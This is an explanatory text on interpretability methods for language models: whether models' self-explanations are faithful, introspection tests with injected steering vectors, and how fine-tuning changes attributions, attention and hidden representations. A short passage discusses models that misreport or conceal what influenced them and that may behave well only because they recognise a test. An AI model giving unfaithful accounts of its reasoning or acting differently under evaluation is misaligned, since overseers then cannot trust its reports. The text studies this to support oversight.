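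The evidence on self-explanations is mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested leading models in seven domains and found that their behaviour could be predicted better with their explanations than without them. It also reports a self-knowledge advantage, meaning the models had useful information about themselves that other explainers lacked.

*Would this change your answer?* found no such advantage in a different task. In one case, Gemma 3 gave a wrong description of what a short piece of code did in 26 of 30 replies, and renaming two parameters reduced this to one in 30. The researchers collected many such edits and asked models whether each would change their own behaviour. Unlike the usual cue test, this one included edits that made little difference, so a model could not do well by always answering yes.

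After training on these questions, two Qwen models predicted their own behaviour much better, but only about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a separate model that had read the same conversations. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and vice versa. These were small models answering yes-or-no questions, so larger models that write full explanations may still have an advantage over other models in explaining their own behaviour.

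The same researchers also trained models to write full explanations. These helped weaker readers but misled stronger ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. A simulatability score therefore depends on the reader as well as the explanation.

### Turning stated reasons into coordinates

Chen, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *LAMP*, use a model's stated reasons as the inputs to a local linear surrogate. The method, which they presented at the AISTATS conference in 2026, needs only text:

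1. The model classifies a text, states a probability p, and lists its reasons with an importance weight w for each. In the experiments, the model condensed its reasons to five.
2. The researchers change each weight slightly at random, w̃ = w(1 + ε), and send the reasons back with the new weights.
3. The model states a new probability. Steps 2 and 3 repeat many times.
4. A regression fits p ≈ β₁w̃₁ + … + β₅w̃₅.

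If the refund model gives the age of the payment a weight of 0.6, the bank might send back 0.66 and see whether the stated probability of denial rises. A large coefficient β means the probability responds strongly to that weight. Very small changes are hard to distinguish from noise, and large ones may go beyond the range where a straight line fits. Chen and colleagues therefore estimate a suitable range from the data and discard changes outside it.

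Across four models and three tasks, the fitted formula explained between 16% and 42% of the variation in the stated probabilities. Chen and colleagues attribute the modest figures partly to confident answers, whose probabilities hardly move when the weights change. They also had a language model rewrite the texts to reflect different weights. The surrogates generally predicted the probabilities for these new texts better than a constant guess.

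The rewriting test is weaker than it looks, because the model supplied both the probability and the weights for each new text. A model that always makes its reasons fit its answer would do well on it. The sorting model that files every letter from one branch as a complaint could list the customer's anger as its main reason and raise its stated probability when told to give anger more weight, while still relying on the letterhead. Chen and colleagues state that they do not aim to test whether the reasons are causally correct. Their conclusion that the reasons can act as genuine control dials goes beyond that aim, unless it refers only to the probabilities the model states.

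Three gastroenterologists also judged the reasons for a set of medical diagnoses. Agreement with the surrogate was 0.697 for GPT-4.1-mini, 0.645 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.461 for Mistral Large, while the physicians' agreement with one another was 0.635. This suggests only that the reasons are plausible, since a model can list medically sensible reasons that it did not use. Disagreement is more informative, because a model's account is inconsistent if it calls a reason decisive but the model's probability doesn't move when the weight changes, unless the original probability was already close to 0 or 1.

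### Reports about internal states

Researchers can test a model's reports about its internal states by creating those states themselves. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) does this, building on a 2025 experiment by Lindsey at Anthropic. While an open-weight model is running, the 2026 study adds a steering vector to its hidden states. The vector is a direction that represents a concept such as "bread". The researchers tell the model that this happens in half of the trials, and ask whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about.

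In Lindsey's experiment, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms. Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, detected an injection in about 39% of trials with 500 concepts, with no false alarms. At these rates a "yes" is strong evidence of an injection, but if half the trials contain one, a "no" from Gemma still leaves a 38% chance that there was an injection (0.5 × 0.61 / (0.5 × 0.61 + 0.5)).

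For 23% of the pairs of easily detected concepts that the researchers tried, a vector and its exact opposite both led to detection, which should not happen if the vectors only push the model towards answering "yes". The researchers also traced part of the mechanism. "Gate" features in later layers produce a default "no" unless features in the layers just after the injection suppress them. Resetting the gate features to their normal values reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%, so the reports depended on what was happening inside the model.

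The model's default "no" comes partly from training. When the researchers removed the direction in the hidden states responsible for refusals, the model detected 63.8% of weaker injections, up from 10.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%. It had been able to report some of the injections it missed before. A denial may therefore be a trained habit, which is a reason to be cautious when a model denies that a customer's name affected its decision.

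This is good evidence that a self-report can depend on an internal state, but it gives little support to ordinary self-explanations. An injected vector is an anomaly that the model has been told to expect, while the refund model would have to identify which of many normal parts of a prompt led to its decision. Detecting an injection and naming it also rely on largely separate mechanisms, so a model that detects an influence may still misidentify it. The researchers recommend treating such reports as "an auxiliary signal rather than an authority" where safety is at stake.

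### Hypotheses or evidence?

One view is that self-reports are an easy source of hypotheses. If the refund model's explanation cites the age of the payment, the bank can run the request 100 times with that sentence and 100 times without it. These 200 calls measure the sentence's effect more precisely than the 650 calls needed to try all 12 sentences. The test works whether the model introspected or guessed, because it does not depend on the self-report being true. However, the bank may never test a cause the model left out, so it should also try removing some sentences that the model did not mention.

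Others treat self-reports as evidence in their own right. They can cite the improved predictions in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* and the models that wrote out how they had decoded a cue even though they did not need to. This view matters most for questions that no simple edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test.

The studies so far give reason to check a model's self-reports wherever possible. When a report can't be checked, how much to trust it should depend on how accurate the same model's reports have been on similar questions with known answers. Disclosure rates vary too much between models, and between kinds of cue, for one model's record to be good evidence about another's. The bank could build such a record for its own model by planting cues in old refund requests, including many that make no difference to the decision, and asking the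 model for its reasons each time.

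## How does fine-tuning change the words and phrases a model relies on?

The bank's engineer still wants to know why the fine-tuned letter-sorting model flags twice as many letters as the base model did. The engineer can start by explaining the same decision in both models and comparing the results. Suppose removing the word "refund" from a letter lowers the probability of "complaint" by 2 percentage points in the base model and by 40 points in the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned model relies on that word far more than the base model did, at least in that letter. With internal access, the engineer can also check whether attention to "refund" has increased, and which other words the model's weights connect it with.

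Wu, Yao and colleagues made several comparisons of this kind in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following* (2023; presented at NAACL 2024). They studied instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a model on requests paired with good responses so that it does what the user asks instead of merely continuing the text. They mainly compared LLaMA, an open-weight base model, with Vicuna, its instruction-tuned version, and repeated parts of the work with Mistral and Mistral-Instruct. These models are now old, so the measurements are weak evidence about current systems, but anyone can still apply the methods to models with open weights.

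### From removing a word to taking a gradient

Wu and colleagues define the importance of prompt token x_n to response token y_m as

I(n, m) = p(y_m | Z) − p(y_m | Z without x_n),

where Z is the prompt followed by the response up to y_m. This is leave-one-out again, with a separate score for every pair of prompt token and response token. A 60-token prompt and a 300-token response give 18,000 scores.

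To speed up the calculation, they approximate these scores with gradients. Each token enters the network as a vector e_n, called its embedding. Let f be the probability of y_m as a function of all the embeddings, and let removing a token mean replacing its embedding with zeros. A small change in the input changes f by roughly the slope times the size of the change, so

f(Z without x_n) ≈ f(Z) − g_n · e_n, and therefore I(n, m) ≈ g_n · e_n.

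Here g_n is the gradient, the list of slopes of f with respect to the numbers in e_n. A single backward pass, the calculation used in training to work out how to adjust the weights, gives the gradients for all the prompt tokens.

Replacing a whole embedding with zeros is a large change, so the approximation can be badly wrong. Suppose the probability is 1/(1 + e^−z), and the full prompt gives z = 6, or a probability of 0.998. If removing one word lowers z to −2, the probability falls to 0.12 and the word's true importance is 0.88. But the curve is almost flat at z = 6, with a slope of 0.0025, so the gradient estimate is only 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02. This problem is called saturation. Integrated gradients, a method that takes more computation, reduces it by averaging the slopes at many points between an empty input and the real one. This method gave the most reliable attributions of the gradient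 methods compared in *GrAInS* (2025), a paper on using attribution to steer models.

The gradient approximation also doesn't always save time. It needs a separate backward pass for each of the 300 response tokens, while exact scores for the 60-token prompt take only 61 runs, because every run gives the probabilities of all the response tokens. Wu and colleagues report that each prompt and response took about 100 seconds on two graphics processors.

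Wu and colleagues warn that their methods may not be fully effective for closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude, because the methods use weights and gradients. This limit applies to the approximation, but the exact score is an ablation, which a user can compute from outside if the interface returns the probability of a supplied response. The result would differ slightly from the original score, because deleting a token moves the later ones forward one place, while zeroing its embedding leaves an empty position.

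### Which words guide the whole response?

Raw scores are hard to compare across response tokens. If the model gives "the" a probability of 0.9 and "ineligible" a probability of 0.05, removing a prompt word can lower the first by up to 0.9 and the second by at most 0.05. The most informative words in a response tend to be rare and have low probabilities, so raw scores would understate how much the prompt influenced them.

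Wu and colleagues therefore divide each score by the largest score for the same response token, multiply by 10 and round up. If removing each of three prompt words in turn lowers the probability of "ineligible" by 0.04, 0.03 and 0.01, their new scores are 10, 8 and 3. Dividing by the largest score also reduces the error from saturation, since a flat curve shrinks all the scores for a response token together. However, some prompt word nearly always gets a 10, even when the response token depended mostly on the preceding words of the response and hardly on the prompt.

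They next set every score of 7 or below to zero and combine what is left into one importance density for each prompt token:

density(n) = Σ_m S(n, m) / [Σ_m S(n, m)⁴]^(1/4),

where S is the new score. A prompt word with the same score for k response tokens, and zero for the rest, gets a density of k^(3/4). One that influences a single response token gets 1, and one that influences ten gets 5.6. The measure therefore mostly reflects how much of the response a word influenced. Wu and colleagues describe the formula as favouring the word with the higher maximum when two words have the same total, but it does the opposite. Scores of 9 and 9 give 1.68, while 10 and 8 give 1.65.

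The measure is based on the idea that a model following an instruction should keep drawing on it throughout the response. In one prompt, the user asked for an analysis of an email's tone. LLaMA and Vicuna both began by repeating the email, and during this repetition each word of the email mainly influenced its own copy. Only Vicuna went on to analyse the tone, and the instruction influenced more of its response than of LLaMA's.

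### Did instruction tuning make instructions matter more?

Wu and colleagues tested this on three collections of prompts. They marked the instruction in each prompt by hand and judged whether the response followed it. A response passed if it contained usable information, even if it was badly organised or false. They then normalised the density of the instruction words further, to make different prompts comparable, and averaged it.

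| Prompts | Vicuna, instruction followed | Vicuna, not followed | Vicuna, all responses | LLaMA, all responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 1.23 | 0.89 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| LIMA | 1.62 | 1.28 | 1.56 | 1.27 |
| MT-Bench | 1.46 | 0.93 | 1.34 | 1.18 |

The density was higher when Vicuna followed the instruction, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001 in all three collections). But the scores vary a lot between responses (standard deviations of about 0.5). If they are roughly normally distributed, a response that follows the instruction has a higher density than one that doesn't in only about 68% of pairs from Self-Instruct and 76% from MT-Bench, compared with 50% for guessing. Density is therefore useful for comparing averages but a poor way to judge a single response.

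The comparison between the models is harder to interpret. On Self-Instruct and LIMA, LLaMA's average density is close to Vicuna's average for responses that did *not* follow the instruction. LLaMA may have followed fewer instructions, in which case the gap between the models adds little to what we could learn by reading their responses. Comparing only the responses in which each model followed the instruction would help. Having both models score the same text would be better still, since differences in what they wrote also affect the density.

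Wu and colleagues also describe two cases in which density does not match behaviour. In the first, Vicuna rewrote a wordy sentence acceptably, but only the first three words of the instruction, "The sentence you", had much influence, while "rewrite" had little. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model was only pretending to follow the instruction. However, the prompt asked for the same thing in several ways, including "make your writing clearer" and "eliminate unnecessary words", so removing any single word may change nothing, as with the two payment dates in the refund request. Deleting the whole instruction would show whether Vicuna needed it.

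In the second case, a user asked whether job creation or technological progress matters more in an age of automation. Vicuna kept repeating the question's wording and gave contradictory answers. The density was high because the whole prompt counted as instruction, and each repetition relied on it.

Instruction tuning also changed how much each position in a prompt mattered. When Wu and colleagues divided each prompt sentence into quarters, the first and last quarters had the most influence in both models, but the gap between them and the middle quarters was smaller in Vicuna than in LLaMA.

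### The same test without gradients

In *LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales*, Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to turn building regulations into Python scripts that can check a design. They used exact ablation to score how much the models relied on each word of a regulation. They removed each word in turn, except very common ones such as "the", and measured how far the log-probability of the correct script fell.

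Researchers compared three kinds of fine-tuning on a LLaMA model with 3 billion parameters: full fine-tuning, LoRA, and QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a model with its weights compressed to 4 bits. For 79 regulations, they calculated the cosine similarity between the models' word scores, where 1 means the same relative importance for every word and 0 means no relation. LoRA and QLoRA had an average similarity of 0.45, while full fine-tuning had a similarity of only 0.29 to each of them.

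For a rule about pumped drainage, the fully fine-tuned model relied mainly on "Pumping capacity" and "rainfall intensity (mm/hr)", while the other two models spread their reliance over many more words. The three models relied on more similar words for a rule about discharge pipes, where "vertical bends" and "500mm" mattered most. Shi and colleagues suggest that a wide spread may reflect uncertainty. It could also mean that the model uses more of the rule, which is often desirable in a legal text.

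These figures show that models trained on the same examples can rely on different words, but Shi and colleagues did not score the base model, so the figures can't show how fine-tuning changed which words it relies on. They also don't report repeating the training with a different random seed. If two LoRA runs with different seeds had a similarity of only 0.45, the choice between LoRA and QLoRA would hardly matter. Because the scores measure the probability of the correct script, they may not explain why a model wrote a wrong one.

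### Word pairs and concepts in the weights

Ablation and gradients explain particular responses. Wu and colleagues also looked for changes in the weights themselves, without running any prompts. For attention heads, they used this procedure:

1. Take one dimension of the head's query vectors and find the 100 vocabulary words that activate it most.
2. Do the same for the matching dimension of the key vectors.
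3. Pair the words from the two lists, but keep only pairs that are close together in GloVe, an older set of word vectors built from which words tend to occur together.
4. Repeat for every dimension and describe the head by its most frequent pairs.

One dimension of an attention head near the top of LLaMA linked computing terms, such as "backend" with "authentication" and "git" with "curl". Instruction tuning added the pair "GPU" and "motherboard" and removed the pair "convinced" and "confused". Wu and colleagues measured the change in a whole head by comparing its top 100 pairs before and after tuning and calculating the share of all the pairs that appeared in only one list. This share grew towards the later layers.

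They then tested whether heads had gained pairs containing instruction verbs, such as "write", "create" and "classify". For each of 45 such verbs, they took the heads whose number of pairs with that verb had changed and calculated the percentage that had gained pairs. In layers 1 to 8 of the LLaMA family, the average was 66%, compared with 50% for ordinary verbs. Mistral's figures were 69% and 53%. The differences in later layers were not statistically significant in either family. Mistral's early-layer result (p = 0.011) would not remain significant after a strict correction for the study's eight comparisons, but finding the same pattern in both families is more convincing than either result alone.

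The GloVe filter removes word pairs that people would not normally associate, so the procedure would probably miss a connection that fine-tuning taught a head to make between "refund" and one branch's postcode. The procedure also multiplies each head's weights by the original word embeddings. This makes sense in the first layer, but a head in layer 25 receives hidden states that 24 layers have already changed. This mismatch may partly explain why the procedure found no effect in the later layers.

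Wu and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the rows of each feed-forward network's output matrix. This method finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They kept the first 300 directions and listed the 15 words closest to each. They then had ChatGPT summarise each list as a concept and identify which tasks the concept could be useful for. For example, one list from Vicuna's last layer had "CBT", "RTK" and "HRV" near the top, and ChatGPT labelled it "medical abbreviations".

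| Share of concepts useful for | LLaMA | Vicuna | Mistral | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 51.5% | 53.5% | 54.1% | 53.5% |
| Coding | 28.6% | 29.5% | 29.7% | 31.9% |
| Mathematics | 5.0% | 5.2% | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| Translation | 26.3% | 25.3% | 24.1% | 23.3% |

Only the proportion of concepts about coding increased significantly in both families. The proportions about sounds, word forms, syntax and meaning did not change significantly in either. Wu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning directed the models' existing knowledge towards users' tasks, and that the models lost some of their knowledge of other languages.

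A change of one or two points is weak evidence for this. The significance tests use five repeats of ChatGPT's labelling, so they account for ChatGPT's inconsistency but not for how much the shares would vary if someone trained Vicuna again. The 300 directions also cover only about 22% of the variation in the weights. Giving both models the same texts to translate would test more directly whether fine-tuning made Vicuna forget languages, and would need only prompts.

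### How far has attention moved?

A head's attention weights form a table with one row per token, and each row is a probability distribution. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, measure the change in a row by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the weights a before fine-tuning and b afterwards:

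KL = Σ_j a_j log(a_j / b_j).

The change in the head is the average over all rows and all test prompts. With a prompt of just two tokens, the calculation looks like this:

| Token | Weights before | Weights after | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8 × log(1.6) + 0.2 × log(0.4) = 0.193 |

The first token can attend only to itself, so its row never changes. The head's divergence is the average of the two rows' divergences, about 0.10.

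Li and colleagues fully fine-tuned four models on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. The average divergence per layer between attention before and after fine-tuning was roughly 7 to 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and below 1 for the larger Llama-2-7B. They infer that larger models need less change because they already have more reusable features. However, the high values are surprising. If a head originally gave all its attention to one token, a divergence of 7 means that token now gets less than 0.1% of it. Layer averages this high are worth checking for numerical problems, because the logarithm becomes very large when a weight is close to zero. Li and colleagues also found that the layers whose attention changed most were often not the ones that mattered most to the task.

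KL divergence measures how much an attention head's weights have changed, but not whether the head now ranks words differently. If the weights on three tokens go from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03, the divergence is 0.52, although the order of the tokens is the same. If they go to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 instead, the divergence is only 0.10, but a different token comes first. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) therefore adds a rank correlation when comparing a model fine-tuned on clean data with one fine-tuned on corrupted data. A high divergence with a high correlation means that the heads rank tokens in a similar order but give them different weights, while a low correlation means that the order itself differs.

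### Which words gained attention in a search model?

Researchers have to sort tokens into meaningful groups to learn *which* words gained attention. Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026) did this in *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* for RankLLaMA, a version of Llama-2-7B that scores how relevant a document is to a search query. Its developers had trained it with LoRA in all 32 layers. Perlman and colleagues chose three features that search engines have long used: whether two words match, whether a word is rare, and whether a document word is linked to a query word.

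Many heads give most of their attention to the first token of the input, whatever it is. This token is called an attention sink, and it can hide changes elsewhere. Perlman and colleagues leave it out and calculate

N = (attention between pairs with the feature) / (all attention except to the first token).

If 90% of a document word's attention goes to the first token and 2% to the query, the query gets 2/10, or 20%, of the rest. Perlman and colleagues averaged N over 1,000 relevant query-document pairs and subtracted the base model's average from the fine-tuned model's.

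| Attention to | Increased in | Decreased in |
|---|---|---|
| Matching words | Layer 32 | Most other layers, especially from layer 11 |
| Rare words | Layers 8–19 | Layers 20–32 |
| Query words, from document words | Layers 8–22 | No clear region |

The search model's reduced attention to matching words may mainly show that tokens now attend less to themselves. Every token matches itself, so a head that mostly attends to the current token gets a high score for matching. Perlman and colleagues attribute the increase in layer 32 to tokens attending more to themselves. The cut-off for "rare" words is roughly the frequency of the 180th most common word, so nearly every word with much content counts as rare. The middle layers therefore learned to attend more to content words and less to words like "the".

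Perlman and colleagues then compared these shifts with the layers where fine-tuning mattered most for ranking. The base model had an NDCG score of 0.20 and the fine-tuned model 0.91, where 1 means the relevant document always comes first. Versions that kept the LoRA updates to attention in only six consecutive layers, within layers 10 to 18, scored over 0.4 higher than the base model. These versions also kept the updates to the feed-forward networks, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the attention updates.

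Across the 27 sets of six consecutive layers, larger increases in attention to rare words tended to accompany larger improvements in ranking, with a correlation of 0.92. The correlation was 0.71 for links between document and query and 0.37 for matching words. Neighbouring sets share five of their six layers, so the 27 sets provide much less independent evidence than 27 separate sets would. Perlman and colleagues repeated the experiment on a second version of RankLLaMA and found a similar region, in layers 7 to 16, where the updates mattered most and attention from document words to query words again increased. They do not claim that the attention shifts caused the improvement.

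### Tracing a phrase through the layers

Averages over 1,000 documents cannot show how a particular phrase reached a particular decision. DeRose, Wang and Berger (2020), in *Attention Flows*, built a visual tool for this. It works on BERT, an older language model with 12 layers that classifies text and does not write replies. BERT adds a special classification token to the input, and a fine-tuned version makes its decision from that token's final hidden state. The tool works backwards from there:

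1. In the last layer, find every word to which the classification token gives more than a chosen amount of attention in at least one head.
2. For each of those words, find the words to which it gives more than that amount in the layer before.
3. Continue back to the first layer, and join the words into a graph.
4. Do the same for the base model and mark which connections the two graphs share.

In one example, the model had to decide whether "More than 50% of this area grows wheat" answers the question "What percentage of this farmland grows wheat?" DeRose and colleagues selected the phrase "more than 50%" in the fine-tuned model's graph. The phrase drew information from "what" in the preceding layer, and "what" drew information from the rest of the question one layer further back.

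Other traces differed more between the models. When the models had to decide whether one sentence about Doha and Qatar implied another, only the fine-tuned model's path included "capital city". For two sentences that were not paraphrases, only the fine-tuned model connected "looking to" in one with "solid chance to" in the other, the phrases where their meanings differed. The base model attended more to phrases the sentences shared, such as the name of a racehorse.

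DeRose and colleagues had a good reason to use attention instead of gradients. The base version of BERT has no trained classification step, so it makes no meaningful decision whose gradient they could take. Prompt ablation would have the same problem, because removing a phrase such as "more than 50%" can change a model's decision only if the model makes one. Attention can be compared between the base and fine-tuned models even when only the fine-tuned model performs the task.

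However, the graph depends on the chosen threshold. If the threshold is 0.10 and fine-tuning raises a weight from 0.09 to 0.11, a new connection appears even though the weight has barely changed. A path can also look stronger than it is. Multiplying the weights along a path of three steps, each with a weight of 0.3, leaves only about 3% of the original word's contribution, and this calculation ignores everything else the layers do. DeRose and colleagues caution that a word connected by a single long path probably has little influence.

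All seven non-specialists who tried the tool said the fine-tuned model attended better to details relevant to the task. Their answers measure how plausible the graphs looked, and they knew which model was which. The tool also shows one example at a time and cannot summarise many at once. If the bank's engineer found a path from "refund" to the decision in one letter, she would still have to look for the same path in letters the model had not flagged.

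## How does fine-tuning change a model's internal representations?

The information one token takes from another is in the hidden states, not the attention weights. The bank's fine-tuned model could attend to "refund" exactly as the base model did and still flag more letters, because fine-tuning changed what its layers compute from that word.

Researchers compare the hidden states of two models with several tools.

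| Tool | What it takes in | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Centred kernel alignment (CKA) | Both models' hidden states for the same texts | A similarity score from 0 to 1 |
| Probing classifier | Hidden states, with a label for each | How accurately a small model can read the labelled property |
| Logit lens | One hidden state and the model's final scoring step | A ranking of words in the vocabulary |
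| Sparse autoencoder | One model's hidden states for millions of tokens | A list of features, each with a direction |
| Crosscoder | Two models' hidden states for millions of tokens | A list of features, each with a direction in both models |

### What does a hidden state carry?

A hidden state carries information about anger if someone could tell from its numbers whether the letter is angry. Most methods assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept such as anger corresponds to a direction, so that moving the hidden state along that direction makes the later layers process the letter as if it were angrier. Models seem to have many more concepts than a hidden state has numbers, so the directions overlap (superposition), and a single number rarely stands for anything on its own.

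The individual numbers are also partly arbitrary. If we multiply every hidden state h by an invertible matrix A, and the next layer's weights W by its inverse, then

(hA)(A⁻¹W) = hW,

and the next layer receives exactly what it did before. Every number in the hidden state may have changed while the network's behaviour has not. Two models trained from different random starting values can therefore represent the same concept in different positions. A fine-tuned model starts with the base model's arrangement, so comparing the two number by number makes more sense, especially after light fine-tuning. But the training loss does not reward the model for keeping that arrangement.

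### Comparing the pattern instead of the numbers

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, avoid this problem by comparing how each model arranges a set of inputs. Suppose we run the same n letters through both models. Table X has one row per letter and one column per number in the base model's hidden state, and Y is the same for the fine-tuned model. After subtracting each column's average, linear CKA is

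CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. This is the same as taking the dot product of every pair of letters within each model, and then calculating the cosine similarity between the two resulting tables.

Here is an example with four letters and hidden states of only two numbers:

| Letter | Base model | Numbers swapped | Anger tripled |
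|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (3, 0) |
| Calm | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (−3, 0) |
| Long | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Short | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| CKA with the base model | 1 | 1 | 0.78 |

Swapping the numbers leaves the dot products unchanged, so CKA is 1. Rotating all the hidden states together, or multiplying them by one constant, also leaves CKA at 1. Tripling only the anger direction lowers CKA to (6² + 2²) / (√8 × √328) = 0.78.

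Kornblith and colleagues rejected scores that stay the same under *every* invertible matrix. They proved that such a score gives the same result for any hidden states with at least as many numbers as there are inputs, so it would be useless for 500 letters and 4,096 numbers per hidden state. In their tests on image networks, CKA matched corresponding layers of networks trained from different starting values, which earlier scores had failed to do.

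The 2025 survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* lists CKA among the most widely used measures. However, a low score does not always mean an important change. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) derived how CKA changes when some of the inputs move far away from the rest. By their formula, if 1,000 letters vary in effectively 100 dimensions, moving one typical letter far enough lowers CKA to about 0.01, even though the other 999 have not moved. Moving a whole group of letters can also lower the score sharply while the same classifier still separates the groups perfectly.

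A high score does not guarantee similarity either, because CKA gives most weight to the directions along which the hidden states vary most. If the long and short letters in the example were at 0.1 and −0.1 instead of 1 and −1, a model that lost all information about length would still have a CKA above 0.9999 with the base model. The score also covers only the inputs in the sample, as *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out. The engineer can use CKA as a rough guide to which layers changed, but it does not show what changed, and a score of 0.99 does not rule out a change that doubles the number of flagged letters.

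### Does a better probe mean new knowledge?

To find out what changed, the engineer could train a probing classifier for anger on each model's hidden states and compare the accuracies. A high accuracy can be misleading, because the classifier may have learned the task itself instead of reading an answer that the model had computed. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, trains the same kind of classifier to predict those labels, and calculates

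selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The control task's labels are random, so a classifier can predict them only by memorising which label goes with each word. A classifier that scores 92% on the real task and 90% on the control task may have achieved both scores by memorising words. A score of 88% on the real task and 60% on the control task is better evidence that the hidden states contain the property in an accessible form. When comparing two models, the researcher should run the control task on both, because fine-tuning might make words easier or harder to memorise.

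Even a real gain in accuracy may not come from new knowledge. Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) showed this in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, using BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, three models widely used at the time. They fine-tuned the models on tasks such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a film review is positive, then trained 390 simple classifiers on the hidden states of the base and fine-tuned models. One probing task was to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped.

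For each sentence, the classifiers used either the hidden state of the special first token or the average hidden state over all tokens. The table shows how many points their accuracy on swapped words changed in layers 7 to 12.

| Model | Grammar, first token | Grammar, average | Reviews, first token | Reviews, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +4.7 | +1.5 | −4.6 | −3.2 |
| RoBERTa | +5.4 | +1.7 | −7.2 | −4.9 |
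| ALBERT | +3.4 | +0.7 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

Much of the word-order information that models seem to gain from fine-tuning on grammar was already in the base model, spread over tokens other than the first. Fine-tuning improved a classifier that used only the first token's representation, but at least two-thirds of that gain disappeared when the classifier used the average over tokens instead. The fine-tuned first token also rarely gave better results than the base model's average.

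Mosbach and colleagues suggest that the first token had learned to gather information from across the sentence. When they fine-tuned RoBERTa using the first token's representation, that token's attention became much more even across the sentence in the last three layers. When they used the average of all the tokens' representations instead, the first token's attention changed little. This fits their explanation, but they did not test it by restoring the original attention pattern.

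Drops in accuracy are just as hard to interpret. After fine-tuning on film reviews, the models may have lost information about word order or stored it in a form that a simple classifier could not read. Fine-tuning also made BERT and RoBERTa worse at predicting missing words, mainly because of changes in the last layers. This confirms that the hidden states changed, but it does not show that the models forgot any grammar. These three models are small and old, but the alternative explanations apply to any model.

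### Reading a layer through the vocabulary

A probing classifier can find only a property that the researcher has thought to label. The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no labels. It applies the model's final scoring step to the hidden state of an earlier layer:

p = softmax(U × norm(h)),

where norm is the model's last rescaling step and U is the matrix that produces the token scores. The result is a rough indication of what the model would write if it stopped at that layer. Yang and colleagues used a similar step to turn the output of attention heads into words.

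Suppose in layer 20 the base model's hidden state gives "complaint" a score of 1 and "enquiry" a score of 2, and the fine-tuned model's hidden state reverses these scores. If these are the only two words considered, the probability of "complaint" is 27% in the base model and 73% in the fine-tuned one. The engineer can repeat this for every layer to see where the two models begin to differ.

The scoring step is suited to the last layer's hidden states. An earlier layer may store information in directions that barely affect the scores, so it may contain something useful even if the lens returns a list of unrelated words. Researchers can also apply the lens to the difference between two models' hidden states, and the Activation Difference Lens builds on this.

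### From hidden states to features

Sparse autoencoders also need no labels, and can find concepts that do not correspond to a single word. They describe each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m.

Each direction d_j is a feature, f_j is how strongly the feature is active, and b is a constant. An encoder computes the activations f_j from the hidden state, and a decoder uses them to rebuild it. Training reduces the difference between the original and rebuilt hidden states while keeping almost all the activations at zero. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is most active and give it a name, such as "angry customer". The name is a hypothesis that they can test by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the hidden states or subtracting it.

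Sparse autoencoders trained separately on two models would give two lists that are hard to match up. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic therefore introduced crosscoders in 2024. A crosscoder describes both models with one set of activations but gives every feature two directions, one for each model. The lengths of the directions show how much each model uses the feature:

R = ‖d_fine-tuned‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_fine-tuned‖).

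A value near 0.5 suggests that both models have the feature, and a value near 1 suggests that only the fine-tuned model has it.

### Features that only seem to be new

Many features with values near 1 turned out to be artefacts of the training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced this to the way the original crosscoder keeps activations sparse. Its loss includes a penalty proportional to

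f_j × (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_fine-tuned‖),

which can produce a misleading result in two ways.

Shrinkage can make a concept look unique to the fine-tuned model when the base model has it too. Suppose a concept has strength a in a model and the feature's activation is fixed at 1. Training sets the direction's length x to minimise (a − x)² + λx, where λ is the weight of the penalty. The solution is x = a − λ/2, or zero if a is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 1, a concept of strength 2 in the fine-tuned model and 0.4 in the base model gets lengths of 1.5 and 0.

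The other is decoupling, in which a concept shared by both models can appear as a "new" feature in the fine-tuned model and a "lost" one in the base model. The lengths add up to the same total whether the crosscoder uses one shared feature or a separate one for each model, so the penalty is the same. Minder and colleagues found such pairs pointing in exactly the same direction.

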